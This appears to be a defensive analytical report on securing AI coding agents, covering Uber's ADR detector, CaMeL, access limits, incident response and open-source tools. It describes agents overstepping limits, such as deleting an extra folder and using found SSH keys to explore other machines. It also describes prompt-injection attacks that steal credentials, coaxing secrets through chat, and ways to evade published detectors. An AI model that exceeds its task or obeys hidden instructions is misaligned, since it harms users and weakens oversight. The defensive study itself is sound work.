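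Restoring a snapshot can't recall an email or undo a change to a remote database. The trial run therefore has to be cut off from live systems, which makes the method better suited to builds and local scripts than to an agent that manages cloud servers. A malicious tool could also detect the trial and delay its attack until the trial ends. None of the tests included an attacker who tried this.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

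Approval and detection both fail if nobody recognises that an action is dangerous. Access limits still work in that case, because an agent can't leak a password it can't read.

NVIDIA's red team argues for putting such limits first. In six months of testing, it kept finding the same four weaknesses: agents that answered people who shouldn't have had access, tools that could run any code, unrestricted outgoing connections, and secrets stored in plain text. It recommends, in rough order of importance, restricting who can use the agent, running commands in a hardened sandbox, blocking every outgoing connection not on an approved list, and keeping secrets out of the agent's reach. It also recommends giving each agent no more access than its user and task require, a principle known as least privilege.

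Strict network limits slowed the testers down and made their attacks less reliable, because they had to work entirely through the agent. But they could often still get credentials out through the chat window. They gave the agent ordinary-looking tasks that produced errors, then gradually led it to conclude that the errors involved a secret and to show them the secret. Network restrictions can't prevent this if the agent can read the secret and talk to the attacker.

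Developers often put credentials in environment variables, which keeps them off the disk. This practice needs to change to keep secrets from agents, because an agent that can run commands can print the variables. NVIDIA recommends a secrets manager that gives each credential only to the process that needs it, and short-lived tokens that cover one task. A token that lasts ten minutes will often expire before anyone could find the leak in an hourly log, although an automated attacker could still use it within those ten minutes.

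McDaniel (2026), in *AI Agent Threat Response*, adds that an agent with a valid key looks normal until its other actions reveal a problem, and by then it may have used the key. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which benefits from this argument because it sells tools for finding exposed secrets. But its data show how much an agent on a developer's laptop might reach. In one wave of the Shai-Hulud attacks, more than 44% of the compromised machines held over ten secrets.

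The same approach works for software packages. To counter supply-chain attacks, Uber uses an internal package registry that delays new releases, which gives others time to discover malicious ones. It also scans agents' skills.

### Separating instructions from data

Even a tightly restricted agent needs some access, which an attacker can misuse through hidden instructions. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is meant to prevent such instructions from taking control of the agent. One model reads the user's request, but no outside text, and writes a small program of tool calls. A second model reads the outside text but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and checks each call against security rules.

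If a developer asks for a summary of a Jira ticket, the program might have two steps, fetching the ticket and summarising it. Hidden text in the ticket could spoil the summary, but it couldn't add a step that opens a credentials file.

The interpreter also tracks where each piece of data came from, a technique called information-flow control. Suppose the user asks the agent to email a report to the address in the ticket. An attacker who can edit the ticket can change the address without adding any step. Because the address carries an "untrusted" label, a rule can block the email or require the user to confirm it.

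CaMeL blocks nearly all attacks, but it also prevents agents from completing many harmless tasks. In *SecureClaw*'s (2026) tests, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while the paper's own design completed 59. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) found that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks and retained 31.0% of the agents' useful work. For three of the seven agents, including one that worked on GitHub, it retained none. Both papers promote competing designs, but their results for CaMeL are very similar.

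The main reason is that CaMeL plans before it reads anything. An agent fixing a bug can't know its third step until it has seen the error from its second. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer. Their plans average 41 tool calls, compared with five for CaMeL on AgentDojo, because they have to allow for many situations in advance.

More flexible designs lose less utility. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) describes an information-flow system that lets the agent plan in several rounds, and attributes failures in about 4% of tasks to the system's structure. *Bounded Agents*, whose design limits the authority that agents pass to one another, reports a loss of 8.6 percentage points in interactive use. Flexibility can also weaken the security guarantees. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that some kinds of tasks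 work only if the designer relaxes the defences, and also identified holes in CaMeL's protection.

For now, strict separation suits agents with predictable jobs, such as issuing refunds. A coding agent would lose too much usefulness under strict separation, so a company is better off restricting the agent's access to the network, files and credentials.

### Harm within the agent's permissions

The main objection to relying on access limits is that an agent can do harm with access it legitimately has. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that agents can stay within their permissions and still go beyond the task. The Uber agent that deleted folder "A B" along with "A" had permission to delete folders. CaMeL might not have prevented this, because the model that writes its plan can also misinterpret a request.

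In Uber's expired-certificate case, by contrast, the agent could explore other development machines because it found SSH keys it could use. If the keys had been inaccessible, or had worked only for a task the user had approved, the agent would have had to stop or ask.

Access limits therefore deserve priority against theft and intrusion, where the damage depends mostly on what the agent can reach. They help much less with mistakes inside a project folder, for which a company needs backups or snapshots and a reviewer that compares each action with the request. Li and colleagues similarly propose both sandboxes to contain damage and separate checks on whether an action fits the task.

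### Responding to an incident

Some harmful actions will get through anyway. In the earlier Jira example, the agent sends cloud credentials to an outside server and leaves a scheduled job that repeats the transfer.

The security team should first stop the session and disconnect the machine from the network. Closing the agent isn't enough, because the operating system will still run any job the agent scheduled. The team should also copy the session's logs to a server that the agent can't reach, and suspend automatic deletion.

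Next, the team should revoke the credentials in the stolen file, then any others that the agent could read, unless there is good evidence that it didn't read them. The team should also remove any accounts or tokens that the attacker created with the stolen credentials. Revoking a credential can break a live service, but that is usually worth accepting when an attacker has the credential. If an employee has only pasted it into a prompt by accident, the team that owns the service may have time to install a replacement first. The cloud provider's logs should show whether anyone used the credentials after they leaked.

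The team can then reconstruct what happened. *AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does part of this without a language model. Its "replay" recalculates the diagnosis from the recorded events rather than running the agent again, so another investigator with the same records and rules will get the same answer.

AgentTriage converts each product's logs into a common format and uses call IDs to match each attempted action to its result. It then traces the latest completed action back to the events that led to it, and compares the action with a policy written before the session. AgentTriage must cite the events that support each conclusion. If the necessary events are missing, it reports that it can't reach a conclusion.

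In one example, an untrusted prompt asks an agent to write to a protected file. AgentTriage classifies the event as an attack that was carried out because it finds both the attempted write and a matching result showing that the write succeeded. The agent's own statement that it wrote to the file would not be enough evidence. AgentTriage then lists the defences to repair, starting with the check on the agent's actions, which should have blocked the write, followed by the check on incoming prompts.

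On 120 test cases, 85.8% of AgentTriage's diagnoses were correct on all the main points and had the required evidence. The best alternative, a language model that judged the same records, reached 68.3%. About 3.6% of AgentTriage's individual claims lacked support.

Ying and colleagues used staged incidents on five agent frameworks, which did not include Claude Code, Cursor or Codex, so a company that uses those products would have to write its own converters. AgentTriage also can't find events missing from the logs. In the Jira case, it could explain the command that sent the credentials, but the scheduled job's later transfers would appear only in operating-system or network records. AgentTriage explains one action per run, so an analyst would have to examine any other harmful actions separately.

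Once the team knows what happened, it should delete the scheduled job, remove the hidden text from the ticket and find every other session that read that text. It should also check any skills, settings and standing instructions that the agent could have changed, because a planted line could affect later sessions. If the agent ran unknown code, rebuilding the machine is safer than cleaning it. The team also needs to fix the weakness that made the theft possible, for example by moving the cloud credentials into a secrets manager and blocking connections to unapproved servers.

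Finally, the team should turn the incident into a test. It can plant a similar ticket with dummy credentials and a harmless destination, then check whether the agent opens the file, whether the network blocks the transfer and whether an alert reaches an analyst. As in Caper's tests, the team should pair the attack with a similar harmless case, such as an ordinary ticket that requires the agent to use a credential. If the new rule also blocks the ordinary ticket, developers will soon look for a way to turn the rule off.

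## What the open-source releases provide and what a company must still build

Uber publishes its ADR code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets a company use, change and resell the software without paying. According to Li and colleagues, the repository contained Discovery, the Sensor, ADR-Bench and the Detector in late August 2026. It did not include the Explorer, which searches for new attacks, or Prevention, which stops actions before they run. Without Prevention, users also don't get the credential hook. Li and colleagues hint that Prevention will follow but give no date.

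The public code also covers fewer agents than Uber's own version. In production, ADR records customer-support agents and internal automation as well as coding tools. The packaged Sensor reads only coding tools and desktop applications, so a company that wants to monitor its support chatbot would have to write its own collector.

### What the user has to supply

ADR's Detector needs paid access to models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone without that access can run LlamaFirewall through the same program to check the installation, but this doesn't test the Detector.

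The Detector's reviewing agent also consults three stores of information that a company has to fill itself. The company has to register the MCP servers its staff use and find the source code for each, and replace Uber's generalised security policies with its own. Without the Explorer, its analysts also have to write advice on new attacks by hand. It can probably leave the policies until later, because removing them hardly changed recall in Uber's tests, although ADR-Bench tests policy only weakly.

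The Sensor package writes its records to JSON files. Uber's diagram of the package shows the output going to "Your Detection Pipeline / SIEM" (a central system for storing and searching security logs). The company has to run the Sensor on a schedule, send the files to a server, and control who can read them. It should also expect to write code that passes the records to the Detector, because the quick-start instructions run the Detector on benchmark tasks. The company also needs someone to review the alerts.

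### An outside check of the Sensor

The most detailed outside examination of the Sensor comes from *OpenAIDR*, a separate open-source project that builds on version 1.0.0. Its developers compared the Sensor's records with what they needed and found several gaps:

- Tool calls have no IDs of their own, on top of the missing timestamps mentioned earlier.
- The Sensor records the outcome of a call as either "success" or "unknown", so an investigator can't tell a call that failed from one that the user refused.
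- When Claude Code hands work to a subagent, the subagent's records carry the parent's session ID. The Sensor merges the two, which hides which of them opened a file.
- If the Sensor can't read a file, it prints an error and carries on, so the session is simply missing from the output.

The last gap is the most serious for a security team because it hides broken parsers. The other gaps matter less for detection, since a reviewer can still compare the prompt with the actions, but they would slow an investigation.

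*OpenAIDR* fixes many of these problems. It still uses Uber's parser for Claude Code but has its own readers for Codex and Devin, another coding agent. However, it does not fully replace the Sensor. Its command-line tool leaves out prompts and tool results to protect privacy, and it has no way to upload anything. A company that wants the full conversation has to build OpenAIDR into its own program.

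### How ADR compares with other open tools

Many of the alternatives come from members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA launched in July 2026. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists dozens of their tools, most of which serve a different purpose from ADR.

OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox, limits which files, network addresses and credentials an agent can reach. According to Agent Security Index, the agent never receives the real credentials, so it can't leak them.

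DefenseClaw adds scanning and rules on top of OpenShell. Its principle, according to *Cisco DefenseClaw* (Cankurt, 2026), is that nothing runs until it has been scanned. The tool has separate scanners for skills, MCP servers and code, and a fourth that lists an agent's components. Cisco built it to govern OpenClaw, so it has less to offer a company that has banned OpenClaw, as Uber has.

Perplexity's Numbat is closer to ADR. It is a single program for macOS, Linux and Windows that can check actions before they run and help investigate them afterwards, according to Open Source For You's *Perplexity Open Sources Numbat To Secure Local AI Coding Agents* (2026). It therefore provides blocking and Windows support, which Uber's public release lacks.

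| Tool | Job | Where it runs | Licence | Release and upkeep | Tests by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR (Uber) | Finds agents, records and reviews sessions | Laptops, a company server and outside models | Apache 2.0 | Public since summer 2026; Discovery added in late August | OpenAIDR examined the Sensor; no known outside scores for the Detector |
| LlamaFirewall (Meta) | Screens prompts, agent reasoning and code | Inside the agent application | Open-source code; Meta's own licence for Llama models | Released in 2025 | Uber's comparison |
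| NeMo Guardrails (NVIDIA) | Applies a company's rules to what a model receives and produces | Between the application and its model | Apache 2.0 | Released in 2023; on NVIDIA's August 2026 list | Scores depend on the rules a company writes |
| OpenShell (NVIDIA) | Restricts what an agent can reach | Around the agent | Open source | Version 0.1.7 on 3 November 2026 | Agent Security Index: "Lab: pending" |
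| DefenseClaw (Cisco) | Scans components, enforces rules, keeps logs | On top of OpenShell | Open source | Announced for March 2026 and since released | None known |
| Quarry (Cisco) | Finds suspicious sequences of events | On session records | Apache 2.0 | Released on 28 October 2026 | None known |
| Numbat (Perplexity) | Records, detects and blocks | Laptops | Apache 2.0 | Released in July 2026 | McRee's write-up; no known scores |
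| PyRIT and RAMPART (Microsoft) | Attack systems to test them | Test and build systems | Open source | On NVIDIA's August 2026 list | Not applicable, since they are tests |

OpenShell has the clearest record of maintenance, but its updates also create work. Version 0.1.7 changed its audit log format, which breaks any setup that reads the old one. Several of the other tools are only months old, so it is too early to know whether their makers will maintain them.

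There is little independent testing. McRee (2026), in *numbat*, presents Numbat as a response to monitoring that lags behind what agents can do, which is a reason to have such a tool but not evidence of how well it works. Even the LlamaFirewall result is less informative than it looks, because Li and colleagues seem to have tested it without AlignmentCheck, a language model that compares the agent's reasoning with the user's goal. AlignmentCheck is part of Meta's design, but they don't mention it when they describe the version they tested. In Meta's own tests on AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck and a small classifier together cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%.

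### A company with 500 developers

Suppose a company has a small security team and 500 developers who use Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, mostly on Macs. Uber's larger 2026 figures work out at about 6.7 sessions a day per machine, so this company might have about 3,300 sessions a day. At ADR's published cost of $0.024 per task, reviewing them all would cost about $80 a day, or $29,000 a year. Storage is also manageable, since 13 months of records would fill about 1.3 terabytes if an average session took up one megabyte.

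The analysts' time is harder to predict. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the company would get about three false alarms a day, or roughly an hour's work at 20 minutes each. At 1.15%, the highest rate that Uber's benchmark result allows at 95% confidence, it would get about 38 a day, or nearly 13 hours' work. Correct alerts about leaked credentials would add to that. The company can't know whether it needs two more analysts or a few hours of work a week until it has run the Detector on its own sessions.

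A sensible order would be:

1. **Find the agents.** The company can install Discovery more or less as it is. Arthur's Deckard, an open-source scanner, also searches network logs and cloud platforms, so it can find agents that don't run on a laptop.
2. **Limit what they can reach.** The company moves secrets out of plain files and tries OpenShell on the agents that run without approval prompts. OpenShell supports Claude Code and Codex. The team has to write the access rules and should expect some builds to fail until it gets them right.
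3. **Check prompts for credentials.** Uber hasn't released its hook, but a script that looks for known key formats is a small job. It should run silently at first, so that the team can count false matches before it blocks anything.
4. **Collect session records.** The Sensor works on Macs and Linux, but the company has to build the delivery and storage, tell staff about the monitoring, and run a daily test session in each product to catch broken parsers. Any Windows machines need another tool, such as Numbat.
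5. **Add a few exact rules.** Quarry or Numbat can check for banned agents, known malicious packages and similar clear cases. The team may have to convert the Sensor's records first.
6. **Try the Detector.** It should start with current models in place of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and run silently for several weeks while the team plants test attacks. A full run of ADR-Bench would cost about $7 at the published prices, so the team can afford one every time it changes a model or a prompt.

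The steps that reduce harm even if nobody reads an alert come first. A company that can't spare anyone to review alerts should stop after the fifth step, since the Detector would only produce more alerts that nobody reads.

Even with all six, the company would lack a way to judge risky actions before they run. HOL Guard, a free tool, pauses such actions and asks the developer to approve them, but developers approve nearly everything. Li and colleagues are looking for vendors to develop real-time checks with Uber. A company of 500 is unlikely to be able to build such checks alone and would do better to turn on the automatic reviewers that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their own agents.

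### Should companies publish their detectors?

The main benefit of openness is that people can find faults by reading the code and running it. That is how OpenAIDR's developers found that the Sensor merges subagents with their parent agents. A customer of a closed product might discover the same fault only during an incident.

Published tests can also settle disputes about reported results. Some of Uber's recall figures don't fit a total of 42 attacks, and anyone with access to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 could rerun the benchmark for $7 to find out why. Once the providers retire those models, nobody will be able to repeat the original tests exactly.

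Defenders can also run open tools on their own machines. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, closed AI tools refused to help Hugging Face investigate the July intrusion because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own infrastructure to analyse more than 17,000 actions. The example is better evidence for open models than for ADR, whose code is open but whose verdicts come from closed models by default. A company that wants to avoid such refusals would have to adapt the Detector to an open model and retest it.

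Publication also helps attackers. They can read the triage prompt, learn from the published results that ADR is weak against abused permissions, and rewrite an attack in private until it gets through. The experiments with AutoDojo show how much an attacker can gain from a few attempts. As NVIDIA points out, secrecy doesn't stop determined attackers either, but it does slow them down, because each failed attempt against a hidden detector risks an alert.

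A company can keep some of that advantage by running the public code with its own private rules, threat advice, prompts and planted test files. Secrecy also matters less for the problem Uber sees most, because an employee who pastes a password into a prompt isn't trying to evade anyone. For a company that would otherwise have no detector, the benefits of a public one clearly outweigh the risk. The balance is closer for a likely target of skilled attackers, which shouldn't run the published version unchanged.

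Publishing the code doesn't oblige Uber to fix ADR's parsers when an agent's log format changes. *OpenAIDR* accepts only version 1.0.0 of the Sensor and requires its own code to be rechecked before a move to another version, partly because it relies on the Sensor's internal workings. Uber's instructions for adding a parser are short, and any user can contribute one, so a popular agent will probably get a fix quickly, but users of an unpopular agent may have to write the fix themselves.

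Companies also use free tools to promote what they sell. DefenseClaw sends its records "out of the box" to Splunk, which Cisco owns (Cisco, 2026). It also supports OpenTelemetry's export format, according to Cankurt, so users can send the records elsewhere. NVIDIA campaigns for open models and sells the chips that many companies would run them on. The tools may still be good, but these commercial interests are a reason to give more weight to outside tests, which most of the tools still lack.

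### What the Open Secure AI Alliance has produced

The Open Secure AI Alliance had more than 120 member organisations, including Uber, by early August 2026, but it has produced little of its own so far. Campus Technology reported that month that the alliance had not announced an integrated platform, a reference design or a release schedule (*Tech Industry Leaders Launch Open Secure AI Alliance*, 2026). Its members built the tools associated with it, and those tools don't automatically work together.

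The Open Secure AI Alliance's main joint work is a draft called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which it opened for comment on 4 August. SAFE is the only current proposal listed in the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*. Under the draft, companies would report agent incidents and near misses confidentially, warn anyone affected, and analyse the causes together. Participants would also have to keep detailed records of what went wrong, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). SAFE might later publish detection rules and reusable tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

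Sharing reports of near misses could be very useful. For example, OpenAI's staff noticed unusual scanning about two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. Existing systems for reporting software flaws have no obvious place for such an event, because there may be no flaw to patch. But SAFE can only collect what companies choose to report. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not members in October. Two of those four disclosed the most serious agent incidents of the summer.

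NVIDIA handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in early September. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, had found it "a little troubling" that one company largely directed the group, and expects the move to make rivals more willing to contribute. In October, Mark Weatherford, NVIDIA's head of cybersecurity policy, responded to the suggestion that the alliance was only symbolic by pointing to its size and the hundreds of companies waiting to join. A finished version of SAFE, or detection rules that several members had tested on each other's agents, would be better evidence that the alliance is more than symbolic.
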